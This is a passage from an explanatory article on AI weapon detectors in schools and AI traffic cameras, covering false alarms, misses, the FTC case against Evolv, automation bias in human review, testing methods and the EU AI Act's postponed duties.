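The police were looking for a man in camouflage with a suspected rifle at his shoulder. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), an officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the picture, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a student with a clarinet. The student had come to school as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas dress-up day. The police took no further action.

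ZeroEyes' co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the newspaper, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said the student appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door and that sending the police was better than not sending them. GDN Online's *Florida school on lockdown after AI system mistook clarinet for a gun* reports that the principal, Melissa Laudani, wrote to parents that the student had held the instrument "as if it were a weapon". She asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student told police he hadn't realised he was holding the clarinet that way.

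The software mislabelled a clarinet, and reviewers with military or police experience did not correct it. Sending the police may have been reasonable if the picture was ambiguous, but the dispatchers recognised a possible instrument when they looked more closely, so a more careful check by ZeroEyes might have prevented the lockdown. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union blames time pressure. A reviewer who knows that the computer has reported a gun, and that seconds may matter, will tend to accept the alert.

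The camouflage may also have made the picture more convincing, at least to the reviewers. Nobody has published the software's score for the same pose in ordinary clothes.

People had verified the Kenwood and clarinet alerts before the companies sent them. Yet in WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026), Dmitry Sokolowski, the chief executive of VOLT AI, a competitor, says his company's system would never make the Kenwood error because a person verifies each alert.

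### Scanners that respond to metal

Other weapon detectors decide whether someone is armed without using pictures. Evolv Express, a scanner that students walk through at the school entrance, was in more than 800 American schools by 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Its cameras only help staff find the object. A box appears on a tablet over the place where the scanner has detected something (Louisville Public Media, 2023).

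The FTC said in its complaint against Evolv, quoted by EFF, that the company's scanners detect only metal objects. A laptop and a pistol both contain enough metal to disturb the scanner's field, even though they look nothing alike.

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that Baltimore's city schools gave to a council committee in January 2026. The city system is separate from the county system that includes Kenwood. Evolv scanners in 27 high schools processed 14,000 entries each morning. About 30% set off an alert, or roughly 4,200 alerts a day and 156 per school. Nearly all were for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

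These figures allow a rough estimate of precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The table assumes a 180-day school year, with 80 days completed by the hearing, and the same number of entries and alerts each day.

| | 2024–25 school year | 2025–26, up to January |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2,520,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Alerts | 756,000 | 336,000 |
| Weapons found | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | 0% | about 0.0003% |

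Precision would be close to zero whatever the exact number of days, in large part because weapons are so rare. A far better scanner, with a false positive rate of 1%, would still produce about 25,000 false alerts a year. If it found one weapon in that time, its precision would be 0.004%.

The 30% figure is more informative about the scanner itself. Nearly all the entries were harmless, so the figure is roughly the false positive rate, and the rarity of weapons can't explain it.

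Schools can tolerate so many errors because an alert at the door normally leads only to a bag search. If each search takes 30 seconds, staff at a Baltimore school spend a total of about 78 minutes every morning searching 156 bags. They may also stop looking carefully if they never find a weapon.

*States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) lists repeated false alarms in other districts over spiral-bound notebooks, water bottles and musical instrument cases. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through the detectors so that staff can see what has set off the sensors.

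In April 2026 Pinellas County, Florida, ended a trial of walk-through detectors at two high schools after 10 days. The official reason was upcoming exams, but students had complained of long queues and false alarms. According to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines*, they also said that staff sometimes turned the detectors off to keep the queues moving. False alarms that slow the queues can therefore lead to missed weapons. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* adds that the district found it needed more trained staff and had to adjust the sensitivity. The district dropped the idea of a large rollout.

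### The Utica stabbing

In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through an Evolv scanner. Police say he later attacked a classmate with it. The victim sued Evolv, one of its contractors, the city and the school district, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

Afterwards, school officials increased the scanner's sensitivity, which amounts to lowering a classifier's threshold. Gizmodo, citing the FTC's court filing, reports that this doubled the false alarm rate to 50%. The knife had passed through the scanner's field, so a more sensitive setting might have detected it. But if the 50% refers to harmless entries, the school would have had to stop half the students entering. The district eventually replaced the high school's scanners with traditional metal detectors.

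In a 2021 test at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio, Evolv's scanners also missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. The FTC's filing also describes a scanner that missed an off-duty police officer's gun, while a student's lunchbox set off an alarm.

### What the FTC alleged, and what Evolv agreed to

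In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed in its advertising that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and work faster and more accurately than metal detectors. Evolv had also advertised a 70% saving on labour costs. In 2023 it introduced a more sensitive setting intended to detect more knives, but acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which made the process more like an ordinary metal detector check.

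The FTC also challenged Evolv's evidence. Evolv promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report.

Evolv (2024) replied that the case was about its past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which, according to Ferguson, alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings. But the two sides settled, so no court tested the allegation.

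The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms of the order, which a judge approved on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the order, it may not make claims about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them.

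Schools that had signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 could cancel within 60 days of receiving a notice. The order excluded those that had:

- tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying
- bought 15 or more of them
- added more scanners over 45 days after first using them

Schools that cancelled stopped paying future fees but did not get back what they had already paid. Blad reports that Evolv offered cancellation to 65 districts and five accepted. The others may have been satisfied, but cancelling would have left them without scanners unless they bought replacements.

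### The Wi-Fi sensor at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a weapon detector from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of pictures or a walk-through scanner. Small sensors near the entrance measure how people and their belongings change the signals, and software looks for patterns that it associates with weapons. According to CurvePoint (2026), the sensors also have cameras for calibration and, if a school wants it, for checking an alert afterwards, but the cameras are not part of the detection system.

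CurvePoint began installing the sensors in December 2025, and the school planned to introduce the system in late September 2026, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. By November the district had put the system on hold. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the software had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." The school kept its existing walk-through detectors.

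Even 95% accuracy might not have been enough, because if the software wrongly flagged 5% of harmless entries, a school with 1,500 students would have about 75 false alarms every morning.

CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site and that the company was not supporting operational deployments anywhere. In March, however, CurvePoint had announced a "deployment agreement" with another Pennsylvania district, Montoursville, for four school doors.

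| System | What it measures | Harmless objects that caused alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert and ZeroEyes | Camera pictures | Bag of chips, clarinet |
| Evolv Express | Changes in an electromagnetic field | Laptops, binders, water bottles, lunchbox |
| CurvePoint Wi-AI | Changes in Wi-Fi signals | Binders, metal water bottles, battery packs |

Systems that don't use image recognition can therefore also confuse everyday objects with weapons. Each system takes a limited set of measurements, and some harmless objects give nearly the same measurements as weapons, just as sand and skin share some colours. The type of sensor affects which objects the system confuses. The way a student holds a clarinet can cause a false alarm in a camera system, but should have much less effect on a scanner that responds to metal.

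### A gun outside the picture

Camera systems, unlike entry scanners, can detect only visible weapons. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's software was active at the school but did not detect his pistol.

Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun had not been visible and that the software had not failed to recognise it. The company's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any that were "running visual gun detection". It is unclear from his statement whether a camera without the software recorded the gun. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every suitable camera.

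Lowering the threshold would not have helped in either case, because the software can score only the pictures it receives. A lower threshold would have produced more alerts about phones and umbrellas, but none about the pistol.

The Washington Post, citing CNN, gives a slightly different explanation, that the gunman was too far from the cameras. If a distant camera had recorded the pistol as a few dark pixels, software set to a very low threshold could in theory have flagged them, along with many other dark specks. But Omnilert says the gun never appeared in a picture the software examined.

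If that is correct, the classifier itself made no mistake, although the students in the cafeteria had no warning. A test using only pictures of visible guns would not count Nashville as an error, so the software could still get a perfect score.

Even a correct alert might have come too late, because the shooting lasted 17 seconds. Undark reports that such systems are said to take less than five seconds to capture a picture, have a person check it and alert the police, but the police would still have had to reach the cafeteria.

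Antonyous Henin, a student grazed in the arm by a bullet, is suing Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the software. According to Futurism, the lawsuit alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about limitations that could make the software fail in an emergency. It also quotes Omnilert's advertising, which promised "unparalleled reliability" and suggested that visual gun detection could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Fraser may be right that the gun was out of sight, but the advertising could still have given schools an unrealistic idea of what the cameras could do.

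A metal detector at the entrance might have found the pistol before the student reached the cafeteria, but entrance checks also fail. In April 2024, a student in Dallas walked through his school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed the security lapse on human error. A year later, another student at the same school shot four people after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

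### Do the systems make schools safer?

The best evidence in favour of weapon detectors is that they have found real guns that an ordinary camera could not have seen. In January 2025 Evolv's technology helped to find a loaded gun in a student's backpack. In March 2026 Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in a backpack.

ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. In its statement to Undark, the company described its total as more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". It is unclear how many were real, or how many belonged to people who posed a threat. Neither ZeroEyes' total nor the individual success stories show how many weapons the systems missed.

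Schools also argue that detectors discourage students from bringing weapons. Allison Perkins-Cohen, the chief of staff of Baltimore's city schools, said Evolv "seems to be serving as a deterrent" because the scanners weren't finding many weapons. The scanners may be deterring students, but they may also be missing weapons, or students may have brought few weapons before the scanners arrived. If schools count both finding guns and finding none as success, neither result can show that a detector doesn't work.

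The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts. Seven reported that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some described a strong deterrent effect or large reductions in weapons. One said people now left prohibited items in their cars. These reports deserve some weight because districts know what their staff find, but the districts also chose and paid for the equipment.

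The same study found "no definitive research" showing that the systems reduce incidents. National research had found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation, although some studies reported that fewer students brought weapons. That finding comes from a 2011 review of metal detectors, so it can't show whether newer systems work.

Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world. No federal agency tracks their use in schools. Seminole County, the district where the clarinet alert happened, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for its subscription. According to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the district calls the software an effective deterrent but gave reporters no figures on confirmed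 threats.

In May 2026, staff at two of Seminole County's high schools received tips about armed students. FOX 35's *2 students arrested in separate incidents after guns found* reports that searches found one gun in a student's bag and another on a second student. Camera software could not have detected either gun while it was hidden. The cameras may still have deterred other students, but the two cases show why a district can't rely on cameras alone.

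A useful study would compare similar schools before and after some of them installed detectors, using the same methods to look for weapons in every school. Otherwise, a new scanner might seem to increase the number of weapons just because it finds more.

The lack of evidence matters more because these systems are expensive. Maryland districts reported paying an average of $100,000 for each walk-through detector with AI, compared with $17,500 for a simpler one. Camera software cost about $3,000 per school to set up, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year. David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings and worked briefly for ZeroEyes, argues that the money spent on Omnilert could have paid for a counsellor.

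Some politicians still want to expand weapon detection. By March 2026 Georgia's House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require detectors at the entrances of all public schools, though schools could choose ordinary metal detectors. Its sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the district that includes Apalachee High School, where a shooting killed four people in 2024. Students from the school told lawmakers that the detectors installed since then made them feel safe. The school safety consultant Kenneth Trump urged states to pause before imposing new requirements, because the systems need trained staff and constant attention.

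## What human review and testing can correct

Roadside cameras used to detect drivers holding phones scan far more people than a school's weapon detector does. The Australian state of Queensland has published what happened at each stage to the images its cameras flagged.

### From 208 million checks to 114,000 fines

Queensland introduced the cameras in July 2021. Acusensus makes them, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The cameras photograph the front seats of passing cars, and a classifier checks for a phone in the driver's hand or a missing seat belt. The software crops each flagged picture to protect people's privacy, and then the vendor's staff check it. If they agree it may show an offence, they forward it to the state revenue office, where two people review it before the office sends a fine.

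The figures for 2024 come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the revenue office | 137,000 | about 5% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | about 83% |

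There were fewer pictures than assessments, because the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seat belt.

The software did most of the sorting. At ten seconds each, 2.7 million assessments would take reviewers 7,500 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Checking all 208.4 million would be a year's work for more than 300 people.

The software flagged only 1.3% of what it assessed, but its precision was very low: the vendor's staff rejected about 19 of every 20 flags. The auditors explain that the large number of reviews lets staff check more of the software's decisions while its accuracy improves. Queensland can use a low threshold because rejecting a flag takes a few seconds and the driver never hears about it.

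The revenue office then rejected 23,000 of the 137,000 cases it received, about 1 in 6. Some of these may have been real offences with evidence too weak for a fine, but the second reviewers were not simply approving every case they received.

These figures don't show how many innocent drivers paid a fine. To estimate that, the state would have to publish how many fines it withdrew and why, and even that count would leave out innocent drivers who paid without objecting. The transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week, which could also reveal offences the software missed, but the audit doesn't include what those comparisons found.

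In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, traffic lawyer Avinash Singh says that Australian cameras have mistaken wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. Singh also says that drivers cannot verify how thorough the human review is. Singh earns a living from such disputes and gives no numbers, but the complaint about the review is fair.

### Athens: too many flags to check

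Greece began using eight AI cameras in Athens on 26 January 2026. Unnamed senior police officers told a Greek newspaper that 90 to 95% of the violations the cameras initially recorded were wrong or problematic, according to Ta Nea's *Ο συνοδηγός που δεν φορούσε ζώνη, δεν... υπήρχε καν* (2026). One traffic police unit received about 13,000 recorded violations between early April and mid-May, managed to check 5,500 of them, and confirmed 400.

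Most of the rejected cases had nothing to do with image recognition. About 3,800 were for speeding, based on average speed between two cameras, a method Greek law does not yet allow. In the other 1,300, officers looked at the pictures and found that the software had misread them. If none of the 400 confirmed cases was for speeding, officers confirmed about 24% of the remaining flags, which is still poor but much better than the 7% for all flags.

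The software misread images in which black shirts, reflections, lapels or scarves hid seat belts or made them hard to see. It also mistook vaping devices for phones and head-scratching for a phone call, and it once reported an unbelted passenger in an empty seat.

The Greek transport ministry presents the trial as a success. Ekonomist's *AI kameralar emniyet kemeri takmadıkları için boş koltuklara para cezası verdi* reports that officials confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May, and accepted 52 of 420 objections, mostly over medical emergencies. The police and ministry accounts can both be true, because the police counted flags before review and the ministry counted fines after it. The ministry's figures suggest review removed many errors, but they don't measure the software's accuracy.

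According to Interia's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*, a driver in Athens was fined for scratching an ear, and police cancelled the fine after checking the recording.

The unit left 7,500 of its 13,000 cases unchecked, and the officers told Ta Nea that reviewing everything would be impossible with hundreds of cameras. Greece had invited bids to supply 1,000 AI cameras, but the tender collapsed after companies raised legal objections. At the rate this unit recorded for eight cameras, 1,000 would produce about 1.6 million flags in six weeks.

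### When the reviewer agrees with the software

In autumn 2023 a Dutch police camera photographed Tim Hanssen on the A2 motorway near Weert with a hand beside his head. He was fined €380 for using a phone, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. Hanssen, who develops image-analysis software, said he had only been scratching his head.

An officer almost certainly looked at the picture before the fine was issued. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) infers this from the rule that an officer must approve each fine, and an Oddity Central article in the AI Incident Database says a person confirmed the offence. Neither quotes the police on how the officer reached the decision. The Jerusalem Post says Hanssen was clearly scratching his head, but Oddity Central says that in the picture he seems at first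 glance to be on the phone, and that only a closer look shows his hand is empty.

In a blog post quoted in Boing Boing's *man fined for scratching his head* (2024), Hanssen wrote that the training pictures probably included many people holding a phone to their ear and few or none holding an empty hand there. The software could then identify a phone from the position of the hand alone. When he tested a different program, it recognised a pen in someone's hand but called it a toothbrush near the mouth. He had no access to the police software, so his explanation is a well-informed guess.

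An officer who has approved hundreds of pictures of drivers with a phone at their ear may also expect a phone when the next picture shows a hand in the same place.

Dutch police fined a second driver over a similar picture in 2025. A woman from 's-Hertogenbosch was driving home from the dentist, holding an ice pack to her face after having a wisdom tooth removed, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025). Because she was holding something, a reviewer would have had to identify the object. A few seconds of video might have settled either case, much as the recording did in Athens.

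Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose software wrongly flags 100,000 pictures and each of three reviewers wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of those flags. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three confirm a given flag is 1 in a million, so probably none gets through. If the same 1,000 ambiguous pictures fool all three, 1,000 innocent people receive fines. Real reviewers fall between these two cases, because they look at the same blurred hand but don't always interpret it the same way.

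Reviewers also sometimes lack a fact that is not in the picture. In New York City, cameras issued 3,800 wrong tickets despite human review, mostly to legally parked cars, according to BGR's *AI Traffic Cameras Are Watching Your Every Move*. The transport authority blamed incorrect programming. A reviewer can see that a car is standing at the kerb, but needs to know the parking rules for that spot to notice the error. Google's reviewers similarly lacked information from outside the picture when they judged the fathers' medical photographs.

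### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer may look less carefully because the computer has already checked the picture, or may interpret an unclear shape as whatever the software labelled it.

An experiment with breast X-rays shows how strong the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

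| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggested grade was wrong. These percentages don't apply to traffic cameras, because choosing between several grades of suspicion is harder than deciding whether a driver is holding a phone. But radiologists have years of training in reading images, and there is no obvious reason to expect a police officer or a school principal to be better at resisting a wrong suggestion.

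A short introductory course on AI could conceivably make reviewers too trusting of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public doing an online task, so the result is only suggestive for professionals.

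How often the software is wrong probably matters too. A reviewer at Queensland's vendor sees about 19 bad flags for every good one and so has good reason to doubt each one. At the revenue office, about five of every six cases end in a fine, so approving the next one becomes a habit. If that is right, automation bias is most dangerous at the last check before somebody acts.

### Does a duty to review make poor software acceptable?

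Governments often respond to worries about errors by requiring a person to check the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people usually can't do the checking these policies require, because they have trouble telling good advice from bad and tend either to follow the software or to override it in the wrong cases. As a result, the policies can legitimise poor tools. An agency can buy software that would be unacceptable on its own and defend it by pointing to the reviewer, who then gets the blame when something goes wrong.

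Green would reverse the burden of proof rather than end human review. An agency would first have to justify using the software at all and show evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public could then examine the case and reject it before the agency started using the software.

Other researchers accept that much human oversight is ineffective but try to identify what makes it work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), says the person needs the power to change the outcome, enough information about the situation, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. In practice, reviewers need time to look properly, access to the context, and authority to stop what happens next. A tired reviewer with 3,000 pictures to clear before the end of a shift doesn't have enough time, however well trained.

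Queensland partly supports the more hopeful view. Its reviewers don't approve everything the software flags, and drivers suffer no harm during the review. Green could reply that the state has not shown how often its reviewers approve a harmless picture, which is the evidence he wants agencies to produce. The auditors also found that the transport department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras four years after introducing them.

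Good review also takes a lot of staff time, which weakens the case for buying the software. The Athens police could give reviewers more time for each picture only by leaving more pictures unchecked or hiring more officers. If neither is possible, the remedy is better software, a higher threshold for flagging pictures, or fewer cameras.

An agency can measure how often its reviewers make mistakes by adding pictures with known answers to their work. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which occasionally add the image of a weapon to an X-ray and record whether the screener notices. A traffic authority could mix in photographs of volunteers scratching their heads. If reviewers approved 20 out of 1,000, it would know that a single reviewer wrongly approves about 2% of such pictures.

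### What to test before deployment

A buyer can't tell from a single accuracy figure how many people the software will wrongly flag. In an invented example, two phone detectors each make 100 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 of which show a driver holding a phone. Both vendors can advertise 99% accuracy. Detector A misses 90 phones and flags 10 harmless drivers, while detector B misses 10 phones and flags 90 harmless drivers. The next table shows what happens when a million drivers pass each camera and 1 in 200 is holding a phone.

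| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the vendor's test | 99% | 99% |
| Phones detected | 4,550 | 4,950 |
| Phones missed | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless drivers flagged | about 1,100 | 9,950 |
| Precision | about 80% | about 33% |

Detector B produces nine times as many wrong flags, but it might still be the better choice for an agency with plenty of reviewers. Detector A would suit an agency with few. To choose, the buyer needs separate figures for misses and wrong flags, and an estimate of how many drivers on that road hold a phone.

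The buyer also needs harmless look-alikes from the place where the software will run. Suppose 1 in 100 drivers has a hand near the face for some innocent reason, and the software flags 40% of them but only 0.1% of other harmless drivers. The overall false positive rate is then

$$0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%, and the look-alikes account for four fifths of it. A test set without head-scratchers would put the rate at 0.1%, five times too low. The vendor need not have cheated. It only has to have collected pictures of people driving normally. A school would need different look-alikes, such as snack bags, umbrellas and the instruments from its own band room.

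One way to find them is to run the software on the site's cameras for several weeks without acting on its flags. Staff label everything it flags to measure its precision under real conditions. The trial also shows how many flags reviewers will have to handle each day, which Athens discovered only after the flags had piled up.

A trial that is too short can be misleading. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no wrong flags in n harmless pictures is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so software that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a trial of 300. To show with 95% confidence that a gun detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless passes, a school would need about 300,000 passes without an error. A large school system could collect that many in a day, but a demonstration in a vendor's showroom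 would include far fewer.

Misses are too rare to measure well by checking a random sample of unflagged pictures. A sample of 10,000 would contain only four or five missed phones with detector A, and probably none or one with detector B. Testers can get a better estimate by having volunteers hold phones in many positions on a closed road, in daylight, at night and in rain. They can also check pictures that scored just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, although this won't reveal phones that the software overlooks completely.

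Testers need results by group because an average can hide a high error rate for a few people. Age, sex and skin tone are obvious groups to check, but the errors in Athens are a reason to check clothing too. Suppose a seat-belt detector wrongly flags 5.5% of belted drivers in black tops and 0.5% of other belted drivers, or 1% overall. A waiter who drives to work in a black shirt 220 days a year would be wrongly flagged about 12 times, while a colleague who drives as often in a white shirt would be flagged about once. If reviewers miss the same proportion of errors for both, the waiter is also 11 times as likely to receive a wrongful fine.

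Someone other than the vendor should design the test, or at least see all the results, given what the American regulator alleged about Evolv's "independent" report before the two settled. The test should also cover how people respond to a flag and pass on messages about it, since cancelling the alert at Kenwood High School did not keep the police away.

### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this testing and review compulsory for AI systems classed as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions. The article sets no minimum and does not require providers to publish precision at a realistic base rate, so a provider might comply with a figure of little use to the buyer. Article 10 is more helpful because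 it requires training and test data to reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, which is a good argument for including local look-alikes.

Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article lists automation bias as something reviewers should remain aware of. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues recommend. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify individuals, such as face matching, so a Dutch officer could still approve a phone fine alone.

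High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and their users must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The logs could help with disputes like Hanssen's if they included the score, the software version, and the times when the officer opened and approved the picture. An appeal body could then see how long the officer had looked at it. The Act does not list these details for ordinary high-risk systems, so what the logs contain depends partly on the provider.

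None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than two weeks before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of that ban, which applies to image generators, not to software that searches for such pictures.

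The National Law Review names law enforcement, education and critical infrastructure among the areas covered by the rules for stand-alone systems. A system used by a police force or a school is high-risk only if it matches one of the specific uses in Annex III of the Act, and many image classifiers don't clearly match any of them.

| Use within the EU | Closest entry in Annex III | Probably high-risk? |
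|---|---|---|
| Police classifier for seized pictures | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Unclear |
| Roadside phone camera | Safety components for managing road traffic | Probably not |
| Gun detector in a school | Admissions, assessment, placement, cheating in tests | Probably not |
| Nudity filter or abuse scanning by a company | None | Probably not |

The police classifier is the hardest case. Finding pictures on a seized computer is different from judging whether evidence is reliable, and the Act has an exception for systems that only do preparatory work and don't pose a significant risk. A classifier that puts pictures in order for an officer could fall under that exception. One that grades them for use in court is less likely to, especially if the prosecutor relies on the grade.

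A phone-detection camera may improve road safety by deterring drivers, but it is hard to call it a safety component because traffic can flow safely when it breaks down. The education entries cover decisions about learning and exams, not weapons. No court has tested these readings because the duties do not apply yet.

The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act can apply to suppliers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. An American company selling gun detection to a French school could not avoid the Act by keeping its servers in Virginia. But if gun detection is not a high-risk use, these provisions would not require the company to publish its accuracy or provide for human review. For the same reason, drivers in Athens or Weert may have to rely on national law to find out how often the cameras are wrong, even after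 December 2027.
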